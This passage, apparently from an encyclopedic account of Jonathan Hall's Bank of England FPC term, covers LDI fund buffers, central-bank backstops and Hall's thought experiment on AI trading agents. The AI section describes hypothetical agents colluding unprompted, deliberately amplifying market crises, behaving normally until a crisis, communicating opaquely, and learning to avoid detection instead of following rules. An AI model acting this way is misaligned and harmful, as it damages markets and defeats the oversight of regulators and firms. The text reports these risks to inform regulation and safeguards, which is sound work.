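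This makes Hall's criticism of small pension funds look a little harsh. In a pooled fund, each investor has a reason to hold back and hope that the others will pay, and one well-prepared trustee cannot solve that. Pinter and colleagues found that pooled funds sold a larger share of their gilts than funds with a single investor, even after allowing for other differences. Breeden said that some of the much larger single-investor arrangements had also added to the pressure. Hall's remedy, a quick and reliable way for the LDI fund to get money from its owners, still fits both accounts.

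### The new standard and its tests

In March 2023 the FPC said that LDI funds should be able to survive a rise in yields of at least 250 basis points. The Bank of England reached this figure by adding 170 points for the worst five-day shock expected in a century, based on 30-year index-linked gilts, to 80 points for the ordinary risks of each fund's holdings. Pension funds should be able to deliver collateral to their LDI funds within five days, and slower ones should hold more. Funds would also need an extra margin for daily movements.

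The FPC could only recommend this, and the Pensions Regulator turned the recommendation into guidance for trustees in *Using leveraged liability-driven investment* (2023). Bailey had told MPs that all the pooled funds were based elsewhere in Europe, so foreign regulators had to act too. The Central Bank of Ireland (2024) announced binding rules in April of that year, with a minimum yield buffer of 300 basis points. European Pensions reported in *GBP LDI-funds in Ireland and Luxembourg to face new yield buffer requirements* that Luxembourg would have the same minimum.

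By 2025 Hall was giving the new buffer as 300 basis points and the old one as 100, but the improvement may be smaller than those figures suggest. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Liability Driven Investment (LDI) Funds* explains that Ireland's rule measures the rise in yields that would reduce a fund's net assets to zero. The Central Bank of Ireland estimated that the typical Irish fund already had a buffer of about 225 basis points on that measure in June 2022. Hall's figure of 100 is probably the rise that funds could absorb before they ran short of cash.

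Funds faced their first test in spring 2023, when the 30-year inflation-linked yield rose by 82 basis points in about two months. Hall reported that they asked for new capital much earlier than they had in 2022. That December, the FPC still saw "areas for improvement" in how funds raised capital (Stapleton, *Bank of England's FPC says 'areas for improvement' on LDI remain*).

In January 2025 the 30-year gilt yield reached 5.4%, as Stapleton reported in *What the gilt sell-off means for pension schemes*. The FPC saw no sign that non-banks were making the rise worse, according to mallowstreet's *Yesterday's news?*. An adviser said in Professional Pensions' *What the Trump tariff trauma means for DB pension schemes* that many LDI funds did not need to ask for capital during the tariff turmoil of April 2025. Hall concluded that the framework had "held up well", but noted that no shock had matched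 that of 2022. The January 2025 rise, for example, was about 30 basis points. Pension funds had also cut their leverage as their finances improved, according to The Pensions Regulator, so the larger buffers do not fully explain this resilience.

The day before Hall's 2023 speech, the Bank launched a harsher but hypothetical test, the system-wide exploratory scenario, to find out how banks and non-banks would react to a severe shock and to one another. In the results, LDI funds met their margin calls from their buffers, which pension funds then topped up. If the pension funds had not paid, the LDI funds would have sold gilts, according to Pensions Age's *UK pension funds more resilient following LDI fund improvements*. So the market still depends on pension funds paying quickly. Pensions Expert's *What the next gilts market shock could look like* lists the BT and Lloyds schemes and the Universities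 Superannuation Scheme among the participants. These are some of the country's largest schemes, so their answers are weak evidence about the small ones that struggled in 2022.

### Why the Bank should stand behind markets

Hall gave his fourth speech to the Confederation of British Industry, an employers' group, on 23 October 2025. *Financial stability and growth* (Hall, 2025) argued that Parliament had been right not to ask the FPC to put stability above everything else. It said that a committee responsible only for stability would make firms insure against every risk, and that finance would then become too expensive to provide, resulting in the "stability of the graveyard".

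Hall drew the idea of balance partly from the ecologist Robert Ulanowicz. An ecosystem that relies on its most efficient routes for food and energy has no alternative if one fails, while one with too many spare routes wastes so much that it stagnates. Lasting systems lie between the two. Hall had already told MPs in 2023 that a market with one main type of investor may be efficient in good times but can suddenly become illiquid. The comparison explains why spare capacity is worth some loss of efficiency, but not how much of it a regulator should seek, which Hall accepted takes judgement.

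The FPC's working standard is that firms should be able to withstand a "severe but plausible" shock. They hold capital, cash and operational capacity for this purpose, which Hall calls self-insurance. Firms should hold more of it when risks build up, as in a credit boom. A big enough shock will therefore overwhelm even firms that have done all that regulators asked. The authorities must then either accept a breakdown or use a backstop, a public tool for such emergencies. That is why Hall called intervention "a feature, not a bug" of good policy.

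The Bank has two such tools for markets. Its new repo facility for non-banks lends cash to pension funds, LDI funds and insurers that own gilts. It is for sound firms that need cash when banks cannot or will not lend. The Bank opens it only when a market is in serious trouble, and charges more than the normal market rate. For the second, the Bank buys gilts for a short time and sells them once the market has recovered, as it did in 2022. This is for firms with too much leverage or risk, because another loan would not help them.

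Hall prefers lending, and said that the Bank would have lent in 2022 if pension funds had been equipped to borrow from it. He urged them to sign up for the facility in advance. But the 2022 crisis does not fit neatly into his scheme, because the pension funds were short of cash while the LDI funds had too much debt. Pinter and colleagues pointed out that this debt made it harder to help the LDI funds with loans. A loan would have worked only if a pension fund had borrowed the money and passed it to its LDI fund as capital, the step that failed in 2022.

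Hall divided the costs of intervention into three:

- **Financial.** The Bank lends at a high rate or buys at a depressed price, so it should make money on average. But the £100 billion indemnity shows how uncertain the Bank and Treasury were in 2022, and one gain of £3.8 billion does not prove that the next operation will be profitable.
- **Political.** Hall thought that public anger at the bank bailouts of 2008 was justified, because banks had insured themselves far too little and no one had explained the rescue in advance.
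- **Moral hazard.** People who expect a rescue have a reason to take more risk.

To limit moral hazard, Hall wanted strict conditions on lending, as he had in 2021. The new facility is open only to regulated, solvent firms. Hall added that the Bank's terms should be harsh enough that a reckless firm would fail before the help arrived, and that regulators should make firms hold more self-insurance through measures such as the LDI buffers and gilt repo reform.

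### Was 2022 a feature or a bug?

Hall is right that anything less than full insurance will sometimes fail, but it is less clear that 2022 was that kind of failure. He described the rise in yields as beyond what anyone had considered a severe but plausible shock, but the funds' own selling produced part of it. If that selling caused half of the fall in prices, the mini-budget alone might have raised yields by only about 65 basis points, well within the funds' buffers of 100 basis points. This arithmetic is very rough, partly because the effect of the selling peaked after the Bank had stepped in. But it suggests that weak self-insurance helped to create the extreme shock that justified the rescue.

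Harriett Baldwin, who chaired the Treasury Committee, suspected that the Bank had contributed too. At the January 2023 hearing she pointed out that, shortly before the crisis, it had announced plans to sell gilts. Bailey replied that the sales had not begun, and that the Bank had since sold £19 billion of gilts without disturbing the market. When he said the Bank had delayed the original plan because of the turmoil, she answered, "You must have thought it was relevant then."

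Hall said that all three costs could become unacceptable if intervention came too early or too often. The Bank bought gilts to calm the market in March 2020 and again in September 2022. Pinter and colleagues saw an advantage in the fixed end date of the 2022 intervention, because a deadline gives pension funds a reason to find the money and may draw private buyers back. The sales on the final day show that some funds still missed the deadline.

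Moral hazard is harder to control when the Bank buys bonds than when it lends. The Bank can choose its borrowers, but when it supports the price of gilts it helps everyone who owns them, including hedge funds that it does not regulate. Hall acknowledged that the public could come to resent such firms as it had resented the banks. A low purchase price helps, since a fund with very high leverage may fail before the Bank starts buying. But a fund that survives until then still benefits, and hedge funds have become much more important to the gilt market since 2022. Stronger self-insurance is the only one of Hall's safeguards that would address this problem directly. For hedge funds, it depends largely on gilt repo rules that the Bank has yet to settle and on regulators abroad.

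## AI trading and the end of his term (2024 to 2026)

In his third speech, *Monsters in the deep*, given at the University of Exeter Business School on 7 May 2024, Hall imagined a market in which neural networks choose and carry out trading strategies by themselves. He called these networks deep trading agents, and asked whether they could exist and whether they would make shocks larger, as leveraged funds had in 2020 and 2022.

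He described the speech as an "extended thought experiment" and said he saw nothing of the kind in markets at the time. Trading firms were cautious about neural networks because they did not want to lose money or break rules. He cited a survey by the Dutch markets regulator of firms that trade with their own money. Most used machine learning, but usually in simple statistical forms. They fed it recent prices, volatility and the orders waiting in the market, but no information about assets' fundamental value.

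### Two ways for a model to fail

A neural network turns inputs into outputs through layers of simple calculations, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them. The language model GPT-3 has 96 layers and 175 billion of these adjustable numbers. Nobody can tell why the model gave a particular answer by reading them.

Hall took his first warning from a 2014 experiment by the AI researchers Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy. They changed a photograph of a panda too slightly for a person to notice, and a neural network then labelled it a gibbon with great confidence. Hall worried that a tiny change in market prices, whether accidental or engineered, might similarly switch a trading model from "buy" to "strong sell". Anyone can see that the network mislabelled the panda, but a manager looking at a pattern of prices could hardly tell whether the model had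 made a mistake or found something important.

A model can also follow its instructions exactly when those instructions are wrong. Hall illustrated this with the paperclip maximiser, a well-known story in which a superintelligent system, told to make as many paperclips as possible, uses up the whole universe making them. A trading agent's goal would be profit. In ordinary times, seeking profit pushes prices towards what assets are worth, which is useful to everyone. But the public wants a stable market, and a powerful enough agent may find cases where instability is more profitable.

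### Val, the value trader

Hall named his first imaginary agent "Val". It would learn from past prices and economic data to estimate an asset's fair price, meaning one that reflects all available information. It would then buy below that price and sell above it, within risk limits. Its managers could refine it by repeatedly choosing between two possible actions, much as developers train chatbots. Hall saw a drawback. People use this method because what they want is hard to write down, so they do not know exactly what goal the model ends up with.

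If Val made more money than human traders, investors would move their capital to Val and the humans would leave the market. Hall had watched this happen on a smaller scale. Early in his career he would set up several trades before American employment figures came out, then race to make the one that fitted the news. Machines became so fast that, he said, no sensible person now expects to make money that way.

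Hall thought Val would bring prices closer to fair value, but he doubted it would make the market safer. He feared the same trade-off between efficiency and resilience that he described to employers in 2025. He thought the neural networks of 2024 were more brittle than people, and that money crowding into Val's strategy would push up leverage, as it had in the days of the hedge fund LTCM.

### Would better models be more alike?

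Brittle models threaten the whole market only if many of them tend to fail together; otherwise they are mainly a problem for their owners. Hall believed they would fail together, but called this an "intuition". He expected firms to settle on the best design and their models to take in all machine-readable data, after which no one would have a financial reason to back a different design. He suggested that human traders vary partly because each can understand only a little of the world, and that a market of models that took in all this data would lose that variety.

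He qualified the idea by saying that models trained on different data, with different settings and for different time horizons, might be as varied as people. He also thought AI might well make markets more diverse at first and less so later.

There is good economic reason to doubt the intuition, because a trading strategy usually earns less as more money follows it. The hundredth copy of the best model could earn less than a weaker model that trades differently, which would give investors a reason to pay for the weaker one. The LTCM episode suggests that they may be slow to do so, because firms borrowed more to keep a crowded strategy profitable. But the traders who crowded together in the 1990s were people, and their limited minds did not give the market enough variety to prevent a crisis. British pension funds sold gilts together in 2022 because they had similar leverage and faced similar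 demands for cash.

Hall acknowledged that stop-loss rules, which make a trader close a position once it has lost a set amount, can also lead to similar trades. Two otherwise different models can sell at the same time if the same fall in prices triggers their limits. He pointed to flash crashes, sudden collapses in which high-frequency firms set off one another's selling, and feared that the same could happen among algorithms with much larger positions.

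There is some evidence that financial firms are coming to rely on the same suppliers of AI models and data. In October 2025 Hall told the Treasury Committee that the share of the three largest outside model suppliers had almost doubled, to 45%, between the Bank and the FCA's 2022 and 2024 surveys of AI use. The share of the three largest data suppliers had risen slightly, to about 30%. These figures are weak evidence about trading, because they cover every use of AI and Hall gave them while discussing what would happen if a supplier failed. But firms that use the same model and data lose some of the differences that might lead them to trade differently.

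### Flo, the trader who watches other traders

Hall's other agent, "Flo", would predict what other traders are about to do. If a large fund has to keep selling an asset that is already cheap, a value trader buys it. Flo would sell alongside the fund, pushing the price further from fair value, and profit from the fall. High-frequency firms already do some of this by studying the orders waiting in the market or sending small orders to see how others respond. Some also practise "back-running", in which a firm that has been trading against a big investor works out what the investor is doing, closes its position and starts trading in the same direction.

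Hall argued that several agents like Flo could learn to collude without being told to, because collusion can be the most profitable strategy when the same traders meet repeatedly. Suppose two traders each make £10 a day if both hold back and £5 if both compete hard. If one competes hard while the other holds back, the first makes £15 that day, but the other competes hard from then on. The first trader therefore gains £5 once and loses £5 on every later day. If a pound tomorrow is worth δ pounds today, and trading has no fixed end, the later losses are worth 5δ ÷ (1 − δ) today. These losses exceed the £5 gain when δ is above 0.5, so each trader then makes more by continuing to hold back.

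Hall's evidence that algorithms can find such strategies came from a simulation by Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2024). They let AI speculators with private information learn to trade in an artificial market. In some conditions the speculators made almost as much as a full cartel would have, although no one had primed them to collude.

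The algorithms reached this outcome in two ways, depending on how much "noise", or trading unrelated to an asset's value, there was in the market. When there was little noise, they learned price-trigger strategies, in which each held back until a price move suggested that another had stopped doing so, and then competed hard. When there was a lot of noise, prices contained too little information for this to work, but the algorithms still learned to trade too cautiously. This can happen if an algorithm loses money on a large trade through bad luck and rarely tries one again. If all the algorithms become this cautious, they all earn more than they would by competing.

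Both routes to collusion are awkward for regulators, who usually look for an agreement between people. Over-caution does not even involve a threat. In the simulation, collusion also made prices less informative and the market less liquid, which matters to a committee concerned with stability. The simulation is weaker evidence about real markets, where managers would change their strategies and high profits would attract new traders. Hall also raised a worry from AI research that agents may develop ways of communicating that people cannot interpret and may change one another's goals as they learn.

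Hall warned that Flo might learn to make a crisis worse on purpose. If the biggest profits come when markets are unstable, an agent that pursues profit has a reason to amplify any shock. It might behave normally for years, because the opportunity would appear only in a crisis. The simulation does not test this, but Hall noted that human traders already have the same incentive, which is one reason the FCA has rules against market abuse.

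### What Hall wanted firms and regulators to do

Hall wanted firms to train their trading agents on examples designed to fool the agents, and to test them alongside other agents in a simulated market. Once in use, each agent would need human supervision, a kill switch, and strict limits on risk and losses. Firms could also take the safer approach of using deep learning to find trading signals and simpler, more predictable programs to trade on them, which he understood to be current practice.

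Updating a trading agent to suit new conditions can make its neural network overwrite what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. So Hall wanted firms to keep testing agents after they had started trading.

Software can produce a simplified explanation of why a complex model acts as it does, but the same explanation may fit several models that differ in important ways. Hall therefore held that a manager who chooses a complex model over a simple one is responsible for any harm that comes from the difference, even if the model's behaviour surprises the manager.

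Hall suggested training agents such as Flo on the regulatory rule book to stop them from abusing the market. He was cautiously optimistic because of a 2022 paper by the AI company Anthropic, which trained a language model to judge and correct its own answers against a written "constitution". Regulators or exchanges could make such training compulsory, but Hall was unsure that they needed to, since managers already had to make their algorithms comply. He wanted firms to keep reinforcing the rules so that the agent would not forget them. They would also have to check that it had learned to obey the rules and not just to avoid getting caught.

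This should work best where the rules are clear. It is harder to say which rule an algorithm breaks if it simply trades too cautiously, as the speculators in the noisy market did.

Stress tests normally measure whether a firm can survive a given shock. Hall proposed tests that would also show how an AI trading agent reacts to the shock, including any hidden tendency to make it worse. Because a small change in prices might cause a large change in behaviour, he thought testers should use AI to search for scenarios in which an agent goes wrong.

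Some of these safeguards protect a single firm but harm the market. A loss limit makes an agent sell when prices are falling. A kill switch at a market-making firm stops it quoting prices when other traders most need them, which is the "jump-to-illiquidity" that Hall had warned about in 2021. The market could break down even if every firm followed his advice, so the FPC has to monitor how similar the agents' trades are, which Hall has admitted is difficult.

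### What he told Parliament in 2025

Hall appeared before the Treasury Committee on 15 October 2025, with one official from the Bank and two from the FCA, for its inquiry into AI in financial services. He said the FPC did not think firms' current use of AI posed a systemic risk, and so had made no recommendations about it. He described the dangers he had discussed in his speech as "hypothetical future worlds" and said a nearer danger was that share prices depended on continued rapid growth in AI companies' revenues.

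The Labour MP John Grady asked whether anyone really understood these models. Hall replied that no one understood them fully, but that how well a firm needs to understand a model depends on what the firm uses it for. A research assistant is much less risky than a trading agent. Tom Mutton, the Bank official, said that firms classed about 70% of their AI uses as low-impact.

Hall expected quantitative and high-frequency market makers to be among the first to use the most advanced technology. He said this was already happening, though at a very early stage. He repeated his two main fears: that models might be so successful that everyone used the same kind, and that they might contain a flaw that appeared only when conditions changed. He thought firms should deal with flaws in their own models, but the FPC would have to monitor the market's diversity.

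Grady then asked whether the Bank had made plans for a crash driven by AI. Hall mentioned the system-wide exploratory scenario, but acknowledged that it had not been about AI. He said the Bank could "definitely" use an AI scenario in such an exercise in future.

The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, listed three risks to financial stability, according to the law firm HFW's *AI in financial services*: herding by AI-driven traders, cyber attacks, and reliance on a few American technology companies. The MPs criticised the regulators for a "wait and see" approach and called for stress tests designed specifically for AI, according to BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*.

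The Bank rejected the criticism on 1 April. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, agreed that stress tests were valuable and cited Hall's evidence, but did not promise a separate test of AI trading. Much of the scenario work she described concerns how investment in AI and its wider adoption could affect the economy and markets. The Bank's second system-wide exercise, under way in 2026, is about private markets.

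One project she mentioned is much closer to Hall's speech. The Bank and its counterparts abroad are using simulations to find out when AI agents would herd and so make a period of stress worse. They could also explore how to build public policy aims into the agents' goals. That would directly test Hall's intuition, and perhaps be a step towards his idea of agents that learn the rule book.

### How the FPC saw the risk in 2026

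In April 2025, the FPC named AI in financial markets as one of four channels through which the technology could threaten financial stability. It reviewed the evidence at a meeting Hall attended in March 2026. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee found little sign that firms were using advanced AI in their core trading and investment. Firms held back largely because they found the systems too hard to interpret and predict, the same weaknesses Hall had stressed in 2024.

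That caution may not last, and the FPC expected risks to rise, perhaps quickly, as better technology changed firms' view of the costs and benefits. It was especially concerned about agentic AI, systems that act with little human input. A firm might profit from such a system without bearing the cost of making markets more prone to sharp moves. The committee asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on the use of these agents in payments and financial markets.

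By the summer the FPC was more worried about cyber attacks. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) describes a significant increase in risk from models that can find and exploit flaws in software. It also notes that the most advanced models were increasingly able to complete complex, multi-stage tasks with limited human input. By then, it was much easier to believe Hall's 2024 argument that a network could one day run a trading strategy by itself.

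*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported on 12 November that Hall had again warned that autonomous AI trading agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that the FPC had examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across firms, and had warned that month that they could add to volatility and to pressure on liquidity.

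### Departure

By 25 March 2026 the Bank of England's biography of Hall showed his second term ending on 31 December instead of 31 August, but did not explain the change. The four extra months kept the seat filled almost until his successor was due to start. In 2020 it had been empty for five months before Hall arrived.

Members can serve no more than two terms. On 24 November 2026, Financial News reported that the Chancellor had appointed Daniel Pinto to succeed Hall for a three-year term from 4 January 2027. Like Hall, Pinto comes from a large American investment bank, but he held more senior posts. He was president and chief operating officer of JPMorgan Chase, ran its corporate and investment bank, and later became a vice chairman. The Treasury Committee has to examine the appointment before he starts.
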